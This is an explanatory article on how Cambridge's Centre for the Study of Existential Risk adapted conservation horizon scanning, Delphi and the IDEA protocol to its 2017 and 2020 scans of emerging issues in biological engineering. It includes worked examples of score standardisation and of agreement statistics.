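# Horizon Scanning in Cambridge's Managing Extreme Technological Risks Programme

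## How a conservation method came to be used on technological risk

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet widely known. Government departments, health agencies and conservation scientists use it, usually by pooling what a varied group of people have noticed and then sifting the results. Between 2015 and 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre concerned with threats that could end human civilisation, ran a programme called Managing Extreme Technological Risks. The Cambridge ecologist William Sutherland had developed a form of horizon scanning for nature conservation, and one strand of the programme applied it to emerging technology, especially biological engineering. Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in expert judgement with a second post at the University of Melbourne, led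 that work.

A horizon scan produces a list of issues, each a possible development with a short summary. Including an issue does not mean predicting that it will happen. In its guide to the method, CSER treats scanning as a kind of foresight, which explores several futures that might emerge, whereas forecasting uses past and present data to make a prediction. According to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), the aim is preparedness rather than accuracy. This makes scans hard to evaluate, since an issue that comes to nothing may still have been worth considering.

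Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish two uses of the method. In exploratory scanning, people look for issues nobha has listed yet, and the first signal might be a single early paper on a new technology. In issue-centred scanning, they watch a known issue and collect further signals that it is or is not emerging. Disease surveillance is close to the issue-centred kind. An Australian web system for animal, plant and marine health once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. In response, the Australian Government changed its policy to require that all used aquaculture equipment be decontaminated on arrival. The Cambridge scans of conservation and bioengineering are exploratory. In both kinds, the decision about what to do usually comes later,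 with other tools and often with other people.

A weakness of exploratory scanning by hand is that scanners find what they are inclined to find. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in their own exercises drift towards issues that are important but already well known. Their remedies are to assemble a varied group, appoint a firm chair, ask each participant whether they have heard of each issue, and score the issues by a fixed procedure. The fixed procedure makes horizon scanning a form of structured expert elicitation, the practice of collecting and combining expert judgements under set rules meant to reduce bias.

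### From RAND to the annual conservation scans

The rules that Sutherland's group adopted go back to the Delphi technique, which researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed in the 1950s. A facilitator puts a series of questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone whose answer lies far from the rest has to justify it, and the panel answers again, for two or more rounds. The hope is that the experts converge on a better-informed judgement. Because the answers are anonymous, an expert's reputation has less influence than it would in a face-to-face discussion. Mukherjee and colleagues (2015), in *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, counted this relief from social pressure as a major strength.

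Sutherland's work on horizon scanning grew out of exercises to compile lists of questions. In 2005 he organised one to identify the 100 ecological questions of most interest to British policy-makers. According to Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014), it became the prototype for similar exercises in other fields, including forestry and mineralogy. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2011) describe the process in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues*. Participants and their contacts supplied 1,003 questions. At the workshop, policy-makers stuck gold and silver stars on posters to mark the questions they wanted to keep. Academics could help with wording but could not vote.

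A horizon scan for the United Kingdom followed, published in 2008, in which participants cut 195 suggested issues to 25. They scored each issue from 1 to 9 on four scales: how likely it was to be imminent, how much it would affect society's objectives, how novel it was, and whether it belonged among the final 25. The later scans combined these criteria into a single score. This is quicker, but a single score can't distinguish a very novel issue of modest consequence from a less novel one of greater consequence.

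The global series began after biofuel policies took conservationists by surprise. Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, and that the European Union took similar measures soon after. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking. He and his colleagues held the first global conservation scan in 2009 and have repeated it every year since, naming each edition for the following year.

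The 2011 paper contains the written procedure that CSER would later borrow. It describes the 2010 round, which went as follows.

1. Each participant put forward one to three issues, with a brief of about 200 words and references for each. The group gathered 71 issues this way, drawing on 158 people.
2. Everyone scored every issue from 1 to 10 for whether it was important yet had attracted little attention, and noted whether they had already heard of it.
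3. The organisers kept the 35 issues with the highest average scores. Participants could rescue any of the others.
4. Two participants researched each surviving issue and considered whether it was as important and as neglected as its summary suggested.
5. The whole group discussed the issues one by one at a one-day workshop. Only the organiser knew who had proposed what, and the proposer had to stay silent until two other people had spoken.
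6. Each participant scored each issue again, privately, this time from 1 to 100. The organisers converted the scores to ranks and averaged them, and the group settled the final 15 by consensus.

Private scoring, feedback and a second round are all part of Delphi, but the open discussion in a room and the closing session, in which participants agree the list together, are not. Face-to-face discussion brings back the problem that people defend their own suggestions and others defer to them. The rule about the proposer's silence is a small remedy for this.

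The format has since settled at about 25 participants and 15 published issues a year. Participants now usually submit two to five issues each. The organisers try to assign the research to non-specialists, because they expect them to have fewer preconceptions and expect the specialists to speak up at the workshop anyway. They also now rank the issues by median rather than mean score, to reduce bias. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000, which at the time came from the UK's Natural Environment Research Council and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), and they often spent less.

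The series is still running. For the seventeenth edition, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 26 participants consulted an estimated 700 people and submitted 96 issues. After removing six on current funding politics and merging duplicates, the organisers circulated 88 for scoring, now on a scale of 1 to 1,000. They gave participants the list in one of three different orders so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same entries. The group discussed 35 issues in September 2025 and published 15 that December. The 15 include plastic fibre-optic cable left behind by military drones, the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on demand for farmland, and "mirror life", hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which might evade immune systems. The organisers also found that somebody had used generative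 AI to prepare two of the submissions. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final list. The Darwin-Hamied Centre at Christ's College, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the RSPB now pay for the exercise.

### The IDEA protocol

While Sutherland's group was refining its scans, researchers in Australia were building another method derived from Delphi. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) arose from Australian Government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers, including Wintle, later tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017), which Wintle co-wrote, contains the fullest instructions.

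A facilitator recruits a varied group, preferably of ten to twenty people, and gives them questions with numerical answers. Each expert works alone to interpret the question and find relevant evidence, then submits a private estimate. An analyst plots all the estimates under code names and sends the graphs back for the group to discuss. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks, for instance, what could make the true figure very high or very low. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

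To get the probability of a single event, the facilitator asks the expert for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. The extremes come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stick to it, and because naming a low and a high figure makes them think about how they could be wrong. For quantities, such as the number of animals in an area, a fourth question asks how confident the expert is, between 50 and 100 per cent, that the true value lies within that range.

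Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to stretch or shrink the ranges before comparing them. With lowest estimate L, best guess B, highest estimate U, stated confidence C and a common target level S, the adjusted limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 10, a best guess of 20 and an upper limit of 40 with 60 per cent confidence, and the analyst wants ranges at 80 per cent. The analyst keeps the best guess at 20 and multiplies its distance from each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33, so the range becomes roughly 7 to 47. To combine the group's answers, the analyst usually averages the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately. Hemming and colleagues defend this method as quick and easy to explain, but acknowledge large cross-validation studies in which it did worse than fitting a probability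 distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

One of their examples shows how a single outlier can distort an average and how discussion can reduce the error. They asked a group of experts to estimate the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef in the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or below, but the remaining guess was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the one who had given the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

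IDEA differs from Delphi in two ways. Experts using IDEA discuss their reasoning directly, while those using Delphi see only an anonymous summary of each other's reasons. IDEA also does not require the experts to agree. They use the discussion to clarify ambiguous wording, share evidence and expose weak reasoning. Each expert then judges alone, and the judgements are combined mathematically even if they still differ.

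The IDEA protocol is for estimating quantities and probabilities. Participants in the bioengineering scans instead gave each issue a single suitability score of up to 1,000, with no range around it, for how plausible, novel and consequential it was. The names used in the published papers obscure this difference. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, cite the 2011 conservation procedure as their method and note that it shares features with Delphi. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, wrote that they had followed the same process with minor adjustments, and called it IDEA.

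The IDEA label is defensible as a description of the sequence, since participants in the scans investigate, discuss and score in private, and the organisers aggregate the scores. The order differs, though, because the assigned research comes after the first round of scoring, by which time about half the issues have been dropped. The larger problem is that the label seems to imply that the scans share IDEA's tested accuracy. The starfish estimate could be checked against a count, but there is no such check for a suitability score of 640, which is partly a judgement of value, and Hemming and colleagues expressly keep value judgements out of their protocol. Wintle and her co-authors on the 2017 scan acknowledged that choosing which issues deserve attention is "an inherently subjective process". Private scoring and open argument may well improve such choices too, but evidence that IDEA makes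 numerical estimates more accurate does not establish that it makes a list of issues better.

### The Cambridge programme

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the programme through grant 0128. The foundation's summary, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, gives the award as $2,744,668, the dates as 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, and the director as Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher. The plan was to start with a preliminary model of what the study and management of extreme technological risks would need, put parts of it into practice, and learn from what worked and what failed. CSER called the programme its flagship project and said its task was to find how such risks "can best be identified, managed and mitigated".

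Horizon scanning serves the first of those aims. The foundation's summary describes the risks as hard to assess because they had received little serious scientific attention, and its two examples, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, were both changing quickly. There is no record of past technological extinctions from which to estimate a frequency. But a new centre could ask people in many fields what they had begun to notice, and conservationists had a tested routine for doing so that cost a few thousand pounds each time. They had adopted it after a technology policy had side effects that nobody had examined beforehand, the kind of experience CSER feared on a larger scale.

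The conservation scans had also been covering technology for some years. Wintle and colleagues note in the 2017 scan that very few conservation practitioners had heard of synthetic biology in 2012, and that a conservation scan the next year flagged gene editing as a way to control invasive species and disease carriers. Work on this grew quickly soon afterwards. They do not credit the scan with that growth, and argue only that an early mention leaves time to prepare.

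The method did not fit technological risk perfectly, though, because a scan favours plausible and novel issues. This puts unlikely catastrophes at a disadvantage, along with well-known dangers that are getting worse. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland allow for "wild cards", issues with consequences so severe that they warrant attention on thin evidence. The organisers have to use their own judgement as well as the scores to choose these, because a single score for suitability does not identify them.

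Wintle was a Templeton-funded researcher at CSER who kept an affiliation with Melbourne's Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis, and so brought the Australian work on elicitation to Cambridge. Sutherland supplied the scanning procedure and co-authored both bioengineering scans. Arcadia, a charitable foundation, funded him separately. He ran the Conservation Science Group in the university's zoology department, which has shared the David Attenborough Building with CSER.

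The strand's main products were the bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020. The foundation counts both among the grant's outputs, although the 2020 paper appeared some twenty months after the money ended. On its programme page CSER also lists:

- the annual conservation scans for 2016 and 2017, with Wintle and Sutherland among the authors of each;
- three papers on IDEA, namely a general account of the protocol, a study of discussion and of giving more weight to experts with better track records, and the practical guide;
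- a "living bibliography" of research on existential risk, with Sutherland among its authors, which uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to find relevant papers.

Templeton was not responsible for everything on that list. The conservation scans had run without CSER since 2009 and would have continued without it, and Wintle acknowledges funding from Melbourne in the practical guide.

The 2016 conservation scan included one issue that could have come from CSER's own agenda, artificial superintelligence. In the 2026 edition, Sutherland and colleagues judged that this issue had developed rapidly. As evidence, they cite AI that identifies species and sorts images and sound recordings, and the risk that money will shift to large organisations able to do research remotely. These are real changes for conservation, but they concern ordinary machine learning and are only loosely related to superintelligence.

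## The 2017 scan of biological engineering

Biological engineering applies the ideas and techniques of engineering to living systems, usually to solve a practical problem. Wintle and colleagues published their scan of the field in the journal *eLife* on 14 November 2017, a year after the workshop at which they chose the issues. They looked for emerging issues that could affect society worldwide and were still little known outside the field.

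### From 70 issues to 20

The 27 participants all worked in Britain or the United States. They included natural and social scientists, engineers, and people from industry and security research. Each consulted colleagues and submitted short summaries of two to five issues. The organisers merged duplicates to produce a long list of 70.

Scores for broad and narrow topics are hard to compare. A topic like "regulation of bioengineering" contains many smaller ones, so it tends to score higher, although most people already know about it and it is too vague to guide a decision. To get issues of similar breadth, the organisers sent participants an example written at five levels, about dual-use research, which people could use to do good or harm. Level 1 was dual-use research as a whole, which was too broad. Level 5 was too narrow, covering a single meeting at the US National Academies about a moratorium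 on "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give an organism new or enhanced properties. Participants were to aim for something like level 3, which was the changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, with the moratorium and the meeting as illustrations.

The example seems to have helped only partly. The final list includes both "human genome editing", a whole field, and the reassignment of codons, a specific genetic technique. Wintle and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that, in their experience, broader issues still tend to rank higher, though they are not necessarily higher priorities.

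Participants privately scored the anonymous summaries for suitability, looking up to about 20 years ahead, and noted whether they had heard of each issue. The organisers converted the scores to z-scores and ranked the issues by their averages. They also split one issue that covered two innovations and merged two pairs of similar issues. Participants kept two low-scoring issues that would otherwise have been dropped, and one later addition brought the shortlist to 34.

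Each participant investigated three or four of these issues before the workshop, so every issue had two or three investigators. As in the conservation scans, they were generally non-specialists.

Sutherland ran the workshop in Cambridge in November 2016. The group discussed each issue in turn, considering how many participants had already heard of it and what was new about it. Participants then scored the issues again in private. In a final discussion of the 20 issues with the highest average z-scores, the group made two changes. They merged one issue into another, which made room for the issue in 21st place. They also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they considered outside biological engineering, with an issue that had ranked slightly lower.

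### What the z-scores do

People use a 1,000-point scale in different ways. Some spread their marks from one end to the other, while others keep them all near the middle. The z-score corrects for this:

z = (score − participant's average score) / standard deviation of that participant's scores

Suppose three participants score issues A, B and C. The first gives them 900, 100 and 500, and the other two each give 500, 560 and 530. The first participant's scores have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of about 327, so A gets a z-score of 400/327, or 1.22. The other two participants' scores each have an average of 530 and a standard deviation of about 24.5, so B, at 30 points above average, also gets a z-score of 1.22 from each of them.

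| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant's scores | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| Scores from each of the other two | 500 | 560 | 530 |
| Average raw score | 633 | 407 | 520 |
| First participant's z-scores | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Z-scores for each of the other two | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Average z-score | −0.41 | +0.41 | 0 |

The raw averages put A first and B last, although two of the three participants preferred B. The z-scores reverse the order. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the usual reason for such corrections, which is that some raters would otherwise dominate the result because they mark more harshly or use a wider range. This is a problem if we trust all raters equally.

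But the correction also discards information. The first participant put A 800 points above B, perhaps because of specialist knowledge, and this now counts for no more than a 60-point difference. The other two may have thought the three issues almost equally good, and the correction magnifies their slight preference. It also removes each participant's average, so someone who thought nearly all 70 issues were poor can't be distinguished from someone who thought nearly all were excellent.

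Converting the scores to ranks, as the conservation scanners did in 2010, loses more information than standardising them. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci point out in *How to Standardize (If You Must)* that ranks discard the distances between values, whereas standardised scores partly keep them. If a participant gives three issues 900, 880 and 100, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3. The z-scores are 0.73, 0.68 and −1.41, which show that the first two were nearly tied.

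There is some evidence that such corrections can do harm. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that they often work badly because people's scoring habits are more complicated than a shift and a stretch. They quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". But conference reviewers typically score only a few papers each, and different ones, so their marks reflect the papers they received as well as their own habits. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) also describes this problem. In the first round of the Cambridge scan, everyone had the same 70 issues, which makes the correction much safer. It still can't help with a participant whose scale is uneven, such as one who puts all the good issues between 800 and 850 and spreads the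 bad ones over the rest.

### How far the participants agreed

An average can hide disagreement, so Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first-round scores with Kendall's W. To calculate W, a researcher converts each person's scores to ranks, adds up each issue's ranks, and compares the variance of these totals with the largest variance possible. W ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone ranked the issues identically. Wintle and colleagues found a W of 0.150 with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, and called the agreement "substantial and statistically highly significant". It was highly significant, but calling it substantial is hard to defend when W is so low.

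They also report 210 correlations between pairs of participants. Twenty-one people make 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs, so the analysis seems to have used 21 score sheets, not 27. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives a formula linking W to the average rank correlation between pairs, which for m participants becomes

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (21 × 0.150 − 1) / 20 ≈ 0.11

This fits the paper's median correlation of 0.112, which means that one participant's ranking typically accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in another's. If the average correlation were zero, 21 participants would still produce a W of 1/21, or about 0.05.

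The p-value is tiny despite the weak agreement because it measures how often W would be this high if the participants had ranked the issues independently. The test statistic is m(n − 1)W, where m is the number of participants and n is the number of issues. Its value here is 21 × 69 × 0.150, or about 217, whereas independent rankings would give about 69 on average, so chance is a very poor explanation. But for any given W, the statistic grows with the number of people and issues. With five people and ten issues, the same W would give 6.75, which is below the 9 expected from chance. A large panel can therefore detect even a very weak tendency to agree with near certainty.

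Other researchers describe values like this more modestly. *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies* treats 0.1 as very weak agreement and 0.3 as weak. *An expert-informed framework of school conditions potentially supporting adolescent physical activity habits* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.115 and 0.163 and calls the agreement limited. W can be misleadingly low when people approve of nearly everything, because that leaves little to rank. *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts* explains a low value this way. That explanation seems unlikely here, since Wintle and colleagues report considerable diversity in the raw scores.

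They do have evidence of some shared opinion, since 48 of the 210 correlations were statistically significant and chance would produce about ten. The highest correlation was a moderate 0.463, though they write that those who agree do so "quite strongly".

The group's ranking is still informative despite weak agreement between individuals, because averaging cancels out much of the individual variation. The Spearman–Brown formula is a standard way to estimate the reliability of pooled ratings. For 21 people with an average correlation of 0.11, it predicts that the average ranking from a second panel of similar people should correlate with the first at about 0.72. The tests that Wintle and colleagues described to the reviewers also suggest that the ranking is informative. Each of the top 20 issues scored significantly better than each of the bottom 23, although they used a fairly lenient threshold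 of p < 0.10. No issue scored significantly better than any of the six immediately below it.

The scoring could therefore separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not reliably the 20th issue from the 26th. Wintle and colleagues sensibly left the published issues unranked so that readers would not make too much of small differences in score, but the cut-off at 20 depends on the same small differences. The reviewers asked for a table of all 70 issues in rank order, which would have shown the issues that narrowly missed the cut. Wintle and colleagues replied that the table would not be very useful, because they had retitled and reworked some of the issues since the scoring.

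### The twenty issues

In place of a ranking, the authors sorted the issues into three time bands when they revised the paper.

| Most relevant in | Issue | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Artificial photosynthesis and carbon capture | Making fuel from carbon dioxide and sunlight |
| Under 5 years | Enhanced photosynthesis | Engineering crops for higher yields |
| Under 5 years | New approaches to gene drives | Limiting the spread of engineered traits in the wild |
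| Under 5 years | Human genome editing | Treating disease and possibly changing inherited traits |
| Under 5 years | Defence agency research | Military money, about two-thirds of US synthetic biology funding in 2014 |
| 5–10 years | Regenerative medicine | 3D-printed body parts and engineered tissue |
| 5–10 years | Microbiome-based therapies | Engineered microbes as treatments |
| 5–10 years | Vaccines and therapies from plants | Faster production than in eggs |
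| 5–10 years | Illegal drugs from engineered organisms | Fermentation in place of crops |
| 5–10 years | Reassigned codons as genetic firewalls | Organisms that can't properly read natural genes |
| 5–10 years | Automated design and testing | Software and robots in place of skilled laboratory work |
| 5–10 years | Biology as an information science | Sequence data that escapes rules about physical samples |
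| 5–10 years | Information security and bio-automation | Tampering with biological data and equipment |
| 5–10 years | Effects of the Nagoya Protocol | Treaty limits on the use of genetic resources |
| 5–10 years | Corporate espionage and biocrime | Theft of trade secrets, extortion and counterfeiting |
| Over 10 years | New makers of medicines | Community laboratories and start-ups |
| Over 10 years | Platform technologies for pandemics | Reusable systems for diagnosis and treatment |
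| Over 10 years | Taxonomy-based risk lists | Safety rules that depend on an organism's name |
| Over 10 years | Shifting ownership models | Open-source and off-patent tools |
| Over 10 years | Critical infrastructure for the bioeconomy | Protecting a dispersed industry without stifling it |

The bands reflect how directly, and therefore how soon, an issue could affect risks to society, which the authors call "a subjective and fuzzy measure". They are not forecasts of when a technology will arrive, which is why platform technologies are in the last band even though their summary mentions some that already existed. Health dominates the list, which surprised the authors because more participants worked on food, agriculture and the environment than on medicine.

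A gene drive is engineered DNA that biases its own inheritance. An animal normally passes a gene carried on only one of its two copies of a chromosome to about half its young. It passes a gene drive to a much larger share, so the trait can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against mosquitoes that transmit malaria or Zika and against predators introduced to islands. Unlike the established method of releasing sterile males, a drive keeps spreading without further releases. It could also spread through an entire species, disrupt food webs and leave a gap for another disease carrier.

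Scientists had already discussed these dangers at length, so the scan focused on ways to limit a drive. One is to build in susceptibility to a particular chemical, which people could then use to control the engineered population. Another is the "daisy drive", which splits the machinery into several parts that animals inherit separately, so that over the generations the parts become separated and the drive stops working. Wintle and colleagues thought better controls might make regulators more willing to permit gene drives, but the ecological uncertainty might still make the risk unacceptable. They also cite a vote in Florida on releasing genetically engineered mosquitoes. Across the county, 57 per cent of voters were in favour, but in the proposed trial site 65 per cent were against.

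The issue called "biology as an information science" arises from the falling cost of making DNA to order. A researcher who wants a gene from a rare plant may no longer need the plant, because a commercial supplier can make the DNA from a sequence in an online database. This has great benefits. In a 2012 test for the US defence research agency DARPA, for example, the Canadian company Medicago made ten million doses of influenza vaccine in plants within a month of receiving a sequence by email.

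The rules on genetic resources, however, mostly cover physical samples. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that came into force in 2014, is meant to give countries a fair share of the benefits when others use genetic material from their territory. A company that works only from the genetic sequence may be able to avoid it. Extending the protocol to sequence data would close that gap, but could also slow ordinary research with paperwork and legal uncertainty. The scan lists the possible burden on research as a separate issue, although both issues depend on whether the protocol covers sequence data.

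A related problem is that governments rely partly on lists of named pathogens to decide which laboratories need special controls and which exports need permission. These lists are easy to apply, but an organism's danger depends on what it can do, and its name may be a poor guide to that. Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, for example, yet the discovery of toxin-producing strains led the US authorities to change their rules. An engineered virus with parts from several related viruses may not fit any name on a list. Rules based on names can therefore restrict harmless organisms and miss dangerous ones. Wintle and colleagues recommend keeping the lists and adding descriptions of the traits that make an organism dangerous. Of the three issues, this one is perhaps the most closely connected to extreme risk, because a gap in the lists could affect the control of pathogens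 that nobody has yet described.

### What the criteria shut out

Wintle and colleagues stress that the 20 issues are not necessarily the most important ones. They left out some issues because they were too well known, too broad or too remote, "not because they were deemed less important". For example, they considered the extreme risk from small groups with malicious intent and growing access to the technology too well known, and adaptive governance too broad. Xenobiology, the attempt to build organisms with a biochemistry unlike natural life's, was among the issues they considered too improbable, difficult or far off.

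These omissions are awkward for a programme about extreme risk. Scoring issues for novelty and plausibility worked against the omitted topics, and the size of their consequences could make up for this only if participants gave it enough weight in their single score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain loss of 100,000 lives, but participants would probably find it much less plausible.

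There is still a good argument for putting novelty first, because a scan that returned the best-known dangers would add little to existing work on them. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of futures methods for biological invasions, distinguishes horizon scanning from surveys of priority issues. If scans put novelty first, a centre like CSER needs a separate procedure for tracking severe risks that it already knows about, and shouldn't take an issue's absence from a scan as a sign of safety. Wintle and colleagues suggest a separate process for remote and speculative issues, though they admit that these can make good horizon-scanning issues.

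The novelty filter was also inconsistent. The abstract describes the selected issues as relatively unknown outside biological engineering, but the authors excluded some issues because people inside the field already knew them well. Much of the list looks doubtful by the second standard. The reviewers remarked that it held few surprises for people in the field, and the authors concede that information security is "arguably a well-recognised threat". They defend including it by noting that automated laboratories create new forms of the threat. A familiar danger could therefore make the list if its summary had a new angle, and malicious use by small groups might have qualified on the same basis.

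Readers could easily miss these limits. On the day of publication, Engineers Ireland described the list as the experts' view of "the major emerging issues in the field". Its article covered 11 of the 20 issues and omitted the one about risk lists.

The reviewers also asked how Wintle and colleagues would advise a research funder with an extra $50 million to spend on synthetic biology. The authors answered that priorities depend on the time horizon that matters to the policy-maker, which gives the funder little help in choosing. The reviewers criticised several summaries as unclear or slanted, and the authors rewrote them. "Human genome augmentation" became "human genome editing", and "low-profile biocrime" became "corporate espionage and biocrime". These changes probably improved the paper, but they mean that participants scored somewhat different issues from the ones readers saw.

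The reviewers cited a 1975 RAND critique of the Delphi method, which found that Delphi exercises confused opinion with systematic prediction and gave an illusion of precision. Wintle and colleagues accepted that Delphi has a mixed record and that trend analysis would probably be better at forecasting well-defined events with good past data. They replied that they were only structuring judgements about complex futures for which no such data exist. Delphi has outperformed ordinary meetings in forecasting studies, and they believe this benefit carries over to broader kinds of foresight, but they offer no direct test of this.

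The group's narrow membership was easier to fix. The paper was originally titled *A 2017 horizon scan of emerging issues in biological engineering*, and the authors added "transatlantic" after reviewers objected that all the participants came from two countries. The authors particularly regretted having nobody from China, where much relevant research is unpublished or hard to obtain from abroad. Industry had less influence than academia, and policy-makers were deliberately left out to keep the group small and close to research. The authors proposed a follow-up exercise in which government representatives would pick out the issues they could act on, and suggested repeating the scan every two years or so with participants from more parts of the world.

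## The 2020 repeat and the scans that followed

Luke Kemp of CSER led the repeat that Wintle and colleagues had called for, and *eLife* published it on 29 May 2020. Kemp and colleagues kept most of the 2017 procedure so they could compare the two lists, but they recruited a more varied group, widened the subject and added new roles.

### A larger panel and a wider subject

Six experts recruited 38 participants from six continents, half of whom had taken part in 2017. (The paper gives the number of countries as 13 but lists 14.) Fifteen participants came from the humanities and social sciences. Most of the 38 still had a background in developed economies, and Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that industry, communities and policy-makers were underrepresented. They also widened the definition of bioengineering to include devices such as implants, and matters that shape the field or result from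 it, such as funding.

After merging duplicates, the organisers had a long list of 83 issues. Over about three weeks, participants scored these as in 2017, except that no participant could give two issues the same score. Their comments led the organisers to merge eight more issues into four. The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went on to the workshop.

Each shortlisted issue had at least two "cynics", participants who researched it before the workshop, largely the same role as the investigators of 2017. Only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop in Cambridge on 9 October 2019, and none of those from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia attended. Sutherland led the discussion, which lasted about ten minutes per issue. Proposers had to stay silent until three other people had spoken, so that the cynics could open with a more neutral account. Everyone then scored the issues again in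 private, and the group accepted the top 20 without changes.

Kemp and colleagues had also considered scoring plausibility, novelty and impact separately, but this would have required up to 249 scores per participant in the first round, and they expected little benefit from the extra work. They had considered asking participants how uncertain they were, but judged that experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty and that the question might encourage overconfidence. They also wanted to stay close to the 2017 method.

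The argument about uncertainty seems inconsistent with the IDEA protocol, which they say they followed and which relies on experts giving ranges. A better argument would have been that a suitability score has no true value for a range to contain. Separate scores would have let readers pick out the issues that participants thought unlikely but very harmful, which a centre for extreme risk particularly needs to see. Asking for them only on the 41 shortlisted issues would have taken much less effort.

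### The new list

The published list is again unranked, and the authors sorted it into the same three time bands. By theme, it looks like this:

| Theme | Issues, with the years until each is most relevant |
|---|---|
| Farming and land | Crops for changing climates (under 5); agricultural gene drives (5–10); microbiome engineering in agriculture (5–10); plants that clean contaminated soil (5–10); plants that emit chemical signals against pests (over 10) |
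| Medicine | Edible vaccines grown in plants (5–10); engineered viruses that kill bacteria, known as phage therapy (5–10); personalised medicine such as cell therapies (5–10); small-scale drug development and manufacture (5–10); replacement organs from pigs (over 10) |
| Data, design and access | Outsourced laboratory work (under 5); protein design by function (under 5); regulation of DNA databases (under 5); genomics combined with computing (5–10) |
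| The brain | Neuronal probes that add new senses (5–10); malicious use of neurochemistry (over 10); governance of cognitive enhancement (over 10) |
| Materials and carbon | Bio-based materials (over 10); better carbon sequestration (over 10) |
| Funding | Philanthropists' influence on research (under 5) |

Several of the issues involve misuse. "Cloud labs" use robots to run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. These labs let people without a laboratory do advanced work, but the staff may never ask what an experiment is for. Better protein design could produce industrial catalysts and cancer treatments, but also toxic agents that are more lethal or more selective. Governments might use new drugs that act on the brain to make a population more submissive. Police use of such drugs could also weaken the norm against chemical weapons in war.

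Other risks are commercial. To protect its sales, a pesticide manufacturer could design a gene drive that makes insects or weeds susceptible to its chemicals again, instead of one that gets rid of them. Some of the technologies were a long way from working. For example, researchers had engineered wheat to give off an aphid alarm signal, which had excellent results in the laboratory but did not reduce aphid numbers in the field.

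Kemp and colleagues describe the list as substantially different from the 2017 one, though they note some links. Both lists include replacement organs, which the earlier group expected to come from 3D printing, and drug-making outside large companies. Concern about military research had narrowed to neurochemistry. Gene drives, plant-made vaccines, engineered microbiomes and carbon capture also appear on both lists, though Kemp and colleagues do not discuss these overlaps. The issues that disappeared include several about rules and security, such as risk lists organised by species name, the Nagoya Protocol and the protection of automated laboratories from hackers.

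They give three reasons for the differences. The first is the wider definition, but by their count it explains only two issues, neuronal probes and cognitive enhancement. The second is that half the participants were new, with a wider geographical spread and a higher proportion of social scientists. The third is that research and the world had changed. For instance, all the research behind the neuronal probes was less than three years old, and evidence on climate change had become more alarming.

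All three explanations are plausible, but the novelty criterion probably contributed as well, because nineteen participants had worked on the 2017 scan and had already heard of everything on its list. Chance must also have played some part. Nobody has run two panels side by side on the same brief, so it is unclear how much two lists would differ even with the same definition, year and type of participant.

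### What the discussion changed

The reviewers made nine requests, which led to some of the most useful figures in the paper. They asked for the long list with its z-scores, statistics on novelty, a comparison of the rankings before and after the workshop, and evidence on whether the devil's advocates had helped. Kemp and colleagues supplied these and put the anonymous score sheets online, a clear improvement on 2017. The reviewers also asked whether any of the 2017 issues had "come into effect". Kemp and colleagues gave a few examples but said a comprehensive answer would need its own method and article.

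Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the discussion. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation shifted people's views.

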